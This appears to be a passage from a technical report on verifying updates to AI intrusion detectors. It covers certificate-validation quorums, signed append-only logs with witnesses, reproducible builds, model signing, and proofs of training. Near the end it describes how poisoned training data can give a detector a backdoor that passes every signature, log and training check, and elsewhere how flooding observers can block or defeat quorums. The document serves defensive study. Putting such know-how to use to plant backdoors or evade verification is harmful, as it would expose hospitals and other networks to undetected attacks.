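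The distance between observers is only a rough guide to how independent they are. When Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues traced routes from Let's Encrypt's observers, those in Ohio and Oregon reached 39% of domains through the same sequence of operators, compared with 28% for those in Ohio and Frankfurt. The rules allow an authority to rent all its observers from one cloud provider, although the 2023 study suggests that using several would be safer.

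### One request, five remote observers

Suppose a hospital requests a certificate for its patient portal. The certificate authority's own data centre in Denver finds the random value, and observers in Ohio, São Paulo, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney then report whether they found it too.

The authority may issue the certificate if there is no more than one dissent. For example, if Singapore received an out-of-date address for the portal, the authority could still issue the certificate because the other four confirm and cover more than two regions.

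If Sydney has the same problem, there are two dissents and only three confirmations, so the authority must refuse. It can retry immediately, but it can't reuse the three confirmations it already has. The rules don't limit the number of attempts.

The regional rule can let a single dissenting observer block a certificate. If four of the observers were in the United States and the fifth was in Frankfurt, a dissent from Frankfurt would leave four confirmations from one region, and the authority would have to refuse the certificate. To avoid this, an authority needs at least two observers outside its main region.

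Now suppose an attacker has diverted Denver's traffic and requests the certificate. If the diversion sends all five remote observers to the attacker's server, the authority issues a bogus certificate. If only Singapore reaches the real portal, the authority can still issue it, and the hospital would have to discover the certificate later, perhaps through public certificate logs. The quorum stops the attack only if at least two observers reach the real site, or if one does and the regional rule lets its failed check block the certificate.

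### Attack, fault or delay

Nearly all dissents have ordinary causes. In the Let's Encrypt data, 1.2% of 451 million checks, or about 5.4 million, produced a dissent, far too many for staff to investigate one by one. In just over half of these, a remote observer could not find the domain's address, most commonly because the domain's DNS servers had not all received the latest changes. About a quarter were connection failures. Some websites' firewalls accepted connections only from the authority's own data centres, and some flood-protection systems treated the burst of checks as an attack.

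In about a fifth of cases, the observer reached a server but did not get the expected answer. This can happen when a website moves to a new host and some observers still reach the old one. An attack can look the same, because in both cases some observers reach a server with the random value and others reach one without it.

Other evidence can help distinguish a DNS delay from an attack. A delay ends once the DNS servers have updated, so a later attempt should succeed. In an attack, observers on the true route keep getting a different result from the others for as long as they stay on it. A route that first appeared an hour ago is also suspicious, although a legitimate website may have changed its internet provider.

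The authority doesn't have to identify the cause before it refuses. This is a reasonable default because a mistaken refusal usually means the owner has to try again, while a mistaken approval could let an attacker read patients' passwords.

Because the present rules count silence as a failure to confirm, an attacker also gains nothing by silencing an observer. An early test version at Let's Encrypt allowed one remote observer to time out, and the 2018 paper warned that an attacker could flood the observer most likely to notice the diversion. Under the present rules, an attacker could still block honest requests by flooding two observers.

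### Applying the design to AI updates

Whether someone controls a domain has one right answer at a given moment, but honest networks can disagree about an update to an intrusion detector. A fixed quorum would count a real difference between networks as a fault and could deny a network an update it needs.

The design suits questions about updates that have one right answer. The question closest to the certificate check is whether the supplier is sending everyone the same file. Before installing an update, a hospital could ask observers in several regions to download it and compare hashes, which would expose a supplier that sent different files to different regions. To detect a special file sent only to its own account, the hospital would also have to compare its own copy.

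Networks that check each other's updates would also need separate observers, but they would have to measure separation differently. Requiring 500 kilometres between observers makes sense when the danger is a local diversion of traffic, but it doesn't help when validators share a detection engine, a set of labels or a faulty definition. A group would need rules about those instead. The equivalent of the ban on shared DNS answers would be a ban on validators reusing each other's test results.

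A group could also copy the fixed quorum and introduce it as Let's Encrypt did, by recording verdicts for some months before acting on them. The veto held by the authority's own check is useful too. If each network installs an update only when its own test passes and the group's quorum is met, dishonest members can delay good updates but cannot force a bad one on a network whose test rejected it.

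Refusal by default does less harm with certificates than with security updates. Certificates can currently last up to 200 days, so an owner who renews two weeks early can be refused several times before the old certificate expires. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, which will leave less time to retry. Delaying a detection update can do far more harm during an attack, so refusal is better suited to faults the group can check quickly, such as mismatched files and crashes, than to disputes about recall.

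The unlimited retries allowed for domain checks would not suit tests of AI updates. A second domain check provides new evidence because DNS servers and routes may have changed, but a second test of the same update on the same traffic should give the same result. If the group drew a new random sample of traffic for each retry, a bad update could eventually pass by luck.

The certificate rules also assume honest observers. An authority runs its own observers or hires them, and Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues explicitly excluded observers that misbehave on purpose. Validators owned by separate organisations may lie. Under the five-observer rule, one lying validator could not block a good update, but two could block every update. A lying validator could also help a bad update pass by approving it, if three honest validators missed the fault.

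Browser makers can enforce the rules for certificates because they control which authorities their software trusts. No comparable body seems to exist for AI defence updates, so a group of networks would probably have to enforce the quorum through its contracts with the supplier.

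## Signed logs and training proofs: checking where an update came from

Observers in several regions can catch a supplier that sends different files to different regions, but only if they download the update at about the same time and compare what they received. A signed public log would let networks check at any time whether they all received the same update. Checking whether the supplier trained the update as claimed is harder and takes far more computing.

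### A log with four updates

A digital signature shows who sent an update, but the supplier can sign two different files and send one to the hospital and the other to everyone else. To catch this, the networks need a shared list of what the supplier has published.

An append-only log can serve as that list. Its operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. Logs of this kind commonly use a hash tree. Suppose a supplier has published four updates, U₁ to U₄. It hashes each file to get h₁ to h₄, hashes these in pairs, and then hashes the two results:

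h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

H is the hash function. The supplier signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint.

When the hospital receives U₃, it needs only h₄ and h₁₂ to check that the file is in the log. It hashes the file to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines the result with h₁₂. If this gives the signed root, the file is in the log. In a log with a million updates, the hospital would need 20 hashes instead of two.

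If the supplier later replaced U₂ with another file, that would change h₂, h₁₂ and the root. If it only added a fifth update, the new root would be H(root, h₅), so anyone who had kept the old root could confirm that the first four entries were the same.

### Two logs that both look correct

The supplier can still create a split view by keeping two trees. One ends with U₄ and the other with a tampered file, and the supplier shows the second tree only to the hospital. The hospital, the bank, the university and the electricity company can each trace their file to a signed root. Every check succeeds because each network compares its file only with the root the supplier gave it.

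The networks can expose this by exchanging checkpoints. If the hospital and the bank hold signed checkpoints that both cover four entries but have different roots, they can prove the supplier lied. If the bank's checkpoint covers five entries, the roots will differ even if the supplier is honest, so the hospital has to ask for proof that the longer log extends the shorter one. But the networks may not compare checkpoints until after the hospital has installed the tampered file.

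Independent servers called witnesses can prevent this. A witness signs a new checkpoint only if it extends the last one the witness verified from the same log. The networks refuse any update whose checkpoint lacks enough witness signatures. The specification *tlog witness* requires a witness to store only the latest checkpoint of each log, so one server can cover many logs. Sigsum, a design for public logs, makes witness signatures part of the log, so users don't have to compare checkpoints with each other to find split views.

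The quorum, or number of witness signatures an update needs, has to be large enough that any two groups of signers share an honest witness. Suppose one of four witnesses may be dishonest. If an update needs three signatures, any two groups of signers share at least two witnesses, and at least one of those is honest. That witness will not sign two conflicting checkpoints, so a split view fails. If an update needs only two signatures, the supplier can show one tree to two witnesses and a conflicting tree to the other two. Both trees then reach the quorum, even though no witness has lied.

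Witnesses do not examine the updates. As transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains, a witness for a log of firmware (the software built into devices) can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Participants called monitors have to read the entries. A supplier could openly log two different files for the same version, and the witnesses would still sign the checkpoint. A group of networks should therefore require one entry per version number, or a stated reason for any variant.

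### CHAINIAC: rebuilding before signing

A log can't reveal whether a file matches the source code that the developers reviewed. An attacker who controls the machine that compiles the code could add a backdoor to the finished program before anyone signs it. Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017), in *CHAINIAC*, address this by having independent servers rebuild each release:

1. The developers review the source code. A policy file, which users receive with their first installation, lists the developers' keys and the number of them who must sign a release.
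2. They send the source code, the compiled program and their signatures to a group of witnesses.
3. The witnesses check the signatures and confirm that the release follows the last one in the log. Some of them, called build verifiers, also compile the source code and check that they get an identical program.
4. If enough of them approve, the witnesses produce one collective signature and add the release to the log.
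5. The user checks that signature and installs the program, without having to compile anything.

CHAINIAC needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses to withstand f dishonest ones, and all but f must sign. The build verifiers have a separate threshold. If too few of them get an identical program, the release doesn't enter the log, and users keep the version they have.

An attacker might also hide new releases from a user, who would then keep running an old version with known flaws. The witnesses therefore sign a timestamp every hour, even when there is no new release. A user who stops receiving timestamps knows that something is wrong.

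Nikitin and colleagues tested the rebuilding step on 127 packages from Debian, a version of Linux. For 20 of them, the rebuilt program's hash did not match the one Debian had published. A mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, because even a different time on the system's clock can change a compiled program. A group that refused every mismatch would have blocked nearly one in six of these packages.

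The whole process took an average of five minutes per package, nearly all of it for rebuilding. The slowest package took 28 minutes. In the earlier example of an attack already under way, a check was worthwhile if it took less than about two hours, so most of these checks would be worthwhile. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes avoiding the delay by having monitors rebuild each release after it has gone out, but a tampered release can then run for a while before anyone detects it.

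A commercial supplier may not want to publish its source code. Under CHAINIAC, it could show the code only to build verifiers who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

### Model signing and witness networks today

Signing is the most developed of these tools for AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that can sign models of any format and size. The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a service that removes the need to manage keys. With Sigstore, the receiver checks the signature against the identity the signer claims, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

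The chip maker NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF (2025) also lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat among the project's contributors. It isn't clear whether any supplier of intrusion detectors signs its models this way.

According to its description, *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later version, is meant to let users check a model's integrity and origin for themselves instead of trusting whoever trained it. A signature identifies the signer and the exact file, but users must still trust the signer's account of the training. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes tamper-proof records of a model's metadata as a future step. Even these would prove only that nobody had changed the record,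 not that it was true when written.

Public witness networks are less mature. The transparency.dev team runs staging witnesses for trials and says its production witness is still in preparation. IPng Networks, an internet provider, offers a testing witness and a staging witness, and promises to support the testing witness until December 2029 (IPng Networks, *Certificate Transparency*). Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its server has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that failures do not alert staff by phone.

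All three take their lists of logs from witness-network.org, so a supplier could apply once to have its log covered by several witnesses. But a hospital that refused any update lacking witness signatures would currently depend partly on trial servers. For now, a group of networks might do better to run its own witnesses, because the software is open source and takes little work to operate.

### Why the same training gives different weights

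CHAINIAC's method should also work for models. A validator could take the supplier's data and code, repeat the training and compare hashes. But two training runs on the same data and code can produce different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and therefore different hashes.

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

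Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training neural networks, split large sums into thousands of parallel calculations. Different types of GPU split them differently, which can change how the results are rounded. Even a one-digit change slightly alters the next training step, and the differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but they got three different models on three different types, even with the same data order and random seed. Such models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual inputs.

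Comparing hashes therefore fails for honest suppliers unless the validator has the same hardware or a way to remove the differences.

### Re-running parts of the training

The simplest response is to accept small differences. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the supplier saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training and records which data it used at each step. A verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the steps up to the next, and accepts the segment if its result is close enough to the saved one.

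Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only some. Suppose a supplier divides its training into 100 segments and adds poisoned data in one of them. A verifier that repeats ten segments at random has a 10% chance of choosing the poisoned one. Jia and colleagues suggest checking the segments in which the weights changed most, because they expect a forged record to contain large jumps.

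The verifier has to be honest, and it sees the saved weights and the training data. The saved states also need a lot of storage. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that each saved state of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, takes up 2.78 gigabytes.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as real training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), some of whom had worked on the original proposal, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forgery could take much less. A forger can hide false steps within the margin of error the verifier allows for hardware differences, and can influence which segments the verifier checks. The paper concludes that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how deep learning works. Although the procedure runs on ordinary neural networks, researchers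 have not shown it to be secure for a model of any size.

A later proposal by Choi and colleagues tests whether the model briefly memorised the data it had supposedly just learned from. Srivastava and colleagues report that the test resists several known forgeries, but point out that models may not always memorise data in this way.

### Finding the first step that differs

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences instead of tolerating them. The supplier calculates with extra digits and rounds each intermediate result. This usually erases the effect of the hardware, but occasionally a result lies almost halfway between two rounded values, and one GPU rounds it up while another rounds it down. The supplier therefore records how it rounded the doubtful cases, and an auditor repeating the training copies those choices. In tests on three types of GPU, the auditor's weights matched the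 supplier's exactly.

Exact matches let the two sides settle disputes with very little work. Each side hashes the weights after every training step and arranges the hashes in a tree. If the roots match, the supplier trained the model as agreed. If they don't, a search finds a step where the two runs diverge.

Suppose the training took 1,024 steps. The two sides agree on the starting weights and disagree on the final ones, and their hashes first differ after step 700. They compare hashes at the midpoint of the remaining range each time:

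| Comparison | Hash after step | Result | Disputed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | match | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | match | 700 |

The search takes ten comparisons because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, and searching a million steps would take 20. Both sides agree on the weights after step 699 and disagree on the result of step 700, so at least one of them calculated that step wrongly. A judge can repeat that step to find out who was wrong.

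The judge relies on evidence rather than votes, so as long as the judge is honest, one honest auditor is enough to expose a bad update, however many dishonest auditors approve it. False accusations fail because the judge's calculation would support the supplier.

The supplier loses the dispute if it doesn't answer in time. This rule stops it from stalling, but an attacker could make an honest supplier lose by flooding it with traffic during the search.

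The supplier has to trust the auditor with the training data, the code and the random seed, because the auditor needs all three. In the experiments, the supplier's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The largest model was GPT-2 with 117 million weights, which the researchers adapted to Shakespeare's writing rather than training from scratch.

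Recording the rounding choices takes about 18 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 91 for ResNet-50, an image classifier. GPT-2's single pass over the Shakespeare text took roughly 2,150 steps, which would produce about 40 gigabytes of records. ResNet-50's 100 passes over its data would produce about seven terabytes. Auditors used almost none of these records, since they had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step.

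A dishonest supplier could also steer the result by choosing whether to round values up or down. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives it little control, because it still has to use the agreed data and only a few values are in doubt. They leave a full analysis to future work.

### Verde: fixing the order of calculation

A newer system, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), avoids the rounding records by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company building a market for machine-learning computing, so they have an interest in the result.

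In Verde, a client gives the same training job to two or more trainers. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee with little computing power settles the dispute in two phases.

The first phase finds the training step where the runs first differ. Hashing the weights after every step is slow for large models, because each hash takes about 15 seconds for a model with eight billion weights. The trainers therefore hash at wide intervals and compute the hashes in between only if there is a dispute. For the 1,024 steps above, each trainer could send 32 hashes, one for every 32 steps. Both would then repeat only the disputed 32 steps and send a hash for each. This takes two rounds instead of ten.

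In the second phase, the referee examines the disputed step, which consists of many operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The trainers send hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle the dispute using the agreed design and earlier hashes. It has to repeat the calculation only if they disagree about the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model.

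At least one trainer must be honest, because if all the trainers agree on the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend trainers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, as trainers using the same data centre might. Every trainer needs the training data, and the referee needs access to it.

Fixing the order of calculation slows training down:

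| Task | GPU | Extra time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 66 million weights | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |
| Training a model with 1 billion weights | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Training a model with 1 billion weights | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| Adapting a model with 8 billion weights | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

With two trainers, training the billion-weight model on the faster GPU takes about 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much GPU time as a normal run. The eight-billion-weight model did not fit in memory for full training, so the researchers tested it only with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The tests measured the slowdown but not the time needed to resolve a dispute. The software supports only one GPU per trainer and 32-bit numbers, whereas developers usually train large models on many GPUs with fewer bits per number.

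### Proving the training without revealing the data

Everyone who repeats the training has to see the data, and a security supplier's data may include its customers' traffic. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For training, the supplier would proceed as follows:

1. It publishes commitments to the dataset and the model, which fix their contents without disclosing them.
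2. It expresses each training step as a set of equations and produces a proof that they hold.
3. It combines the proofs into one for the whole run.
4. The networks check the final proof against the commitments.

No auditor or other trainer has to be honest. The networks rely only on the cryptography and on the correctness of the software.

Kaizen, a 2024 system, was designed for neural networks. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) explains that Kaizen uses the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a very large sum to a check at a random point, and then folds the proofs for successive steps into each other. The final proof stays the same size however long the training runs.

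The drawback is that proofs are slow to produce. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives 15 minutes per training step for the image classifier VGG-11, which is 24 times faster than general-purpose methods of the same kind. Srivastava and colleagues quote 22 minutes from an early version and add that the model was a simplified VGG-11 with ten million weights, trained on 16 images per step. At 15 minutes per step, a proof for 1,024 steps would take 256 hours, or nearly 11 days. With Srivastava and colleagues' own method, training and auditing the same model took about six seconds per step, or less than two hours in total.

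Another system, zkDL, may be faster. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that zkDL can prove a forward and backward pass through a network with ten million weights within tens of seconds, though that figure may not cover the same work as Kaizen's. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), some services save time by proving only randomly chosen parts of the training. Like any spot check, this can miss a single bad step.

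The largest neural network for which researchers have shown a full proof of training appears to have about ten million weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than a model's answers. But smaller models could be useful for intrusion detection. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof by Garg and colleagues for a simple linear model trained on about 262,000 records with 1,024 features. One pass over the data took 72 seconds, not counting preparation, and the proof took up 350 megabytes. Linear intrusion detectors often use far fewer features. *ZKBoost* (2026) extends training proofs to XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

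### Proving a test result instead

For larger models, a supplier could prove how the finished model performs without proving how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. Its name refers to a proof of training, but the proof covers only a test result.

An auditor chooses how to score the model, and the supplier commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test examples only after both steps, so the supplier can't adjust the model to suit them. The supplier then runs the model on the examples and proves the score without disclosing the weights.

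Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, measured separately, so a complete proof could take longer.

A hospital that receives the model file doesn't need this method, because it can run the tests itself. The method makes more sense for a detector that stays on the supplier's servers, like Cloudflare's bot filter, where customers see only the scores. But the auditor has to show its test examples to the supplier, and a hospital might not be willing to hand over its traffic. It would also need new examples for each update.

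### Which check suits an intrusion detector

The methods for checking the training itself differ mainly in whom the networks have to trust and how large a model they can handle:

| Method | Who must be honest | Who sees the training data | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The verifier | The verifier | None securely |
| Dispute search with rounding records | One auditor and the judge | The auditors | 117 million weights, adapted |
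| Verde | One trainer and the referee | The trainers and the referee | 1 billion weights, trained; 8 billion, adapted |
| Kaizen | No other participant | Nobody but the supplier | About 10 million weights |

Many intrusion detectors are much smaller than these models. The tests on other networks' traffic mostly used random forests, decision trees and linear models, which an ordinary computer can train quickly. For such a detector, a validator could repeat all the training with the same software and random seed. If the hashes match, the check is complete. Otherwise, the two sides can search for the first difference, perhaps the first tree in a random forest that doesn't match.

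Access to the data is the harder problem. A supplier could let one or two members of the group, such as the university and the bank, repeat the training under non-disclosure agreements, as CHAINIAC allows for source code. These checkers would be the only protection against a dishonest supplier, so the other members would have to trust that at least one checker is honest.

The supplier could also put the training records into a hash tree and publish the root before training starts. If the hospital had contributed data, it could check that its own records were in the tree, just as it checks for an update in the log, but not that everyone else's records were sound.

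### Correctly signed, correctly trained and still harmful

Suppose an attacker slips false records into the supplier's dataset before training starts, labelling the traffic of a planned attack as harmless. The supplier doesn't notice, trains the model exactly as promised, signs it and adds it to the log. The witnesses sign the checkpoint, the university repeats the training and gets the same hash, and a zero-knowledge proof would also pass. Every network then installs the same backdoored detector.

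These checks can work correctly and still pass a poisoned model, because they prove that the model came from a particular dataset, and poisoning changes the dataset itself. They would catch an employee who swapped the data after the supplier had committed to it, or who altered the weights after training. To detect poisoned data, the networks need to test the model's behaviour or hold a vote like BaFFLe's, and even these can miss a narrow backdoor. Human inspection can miss one too. Nikitin and colleagues acknowledge that honest and competent developers will not find every bug, let alone a backdoor disguised as one.

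An update can also be harmful when no attacker is involved. The decision tree that did almost perfectly on traffic recorded from one network and failed on traffic from another would have passed every check in this section, because it was trained correctly.

A log still helps once someone finds the fault. The group can identify the exact file, warn every network that has it and trace it to a dataset. Going back to the previous model takes some planning, because a system like CHAINIAC stops users from installing older versions. Otherwise, attackers could bring back flaws that the supplier had already fixed. The supplier could instead republish the old model as a new release, which the witnesses would have to sign like any other.
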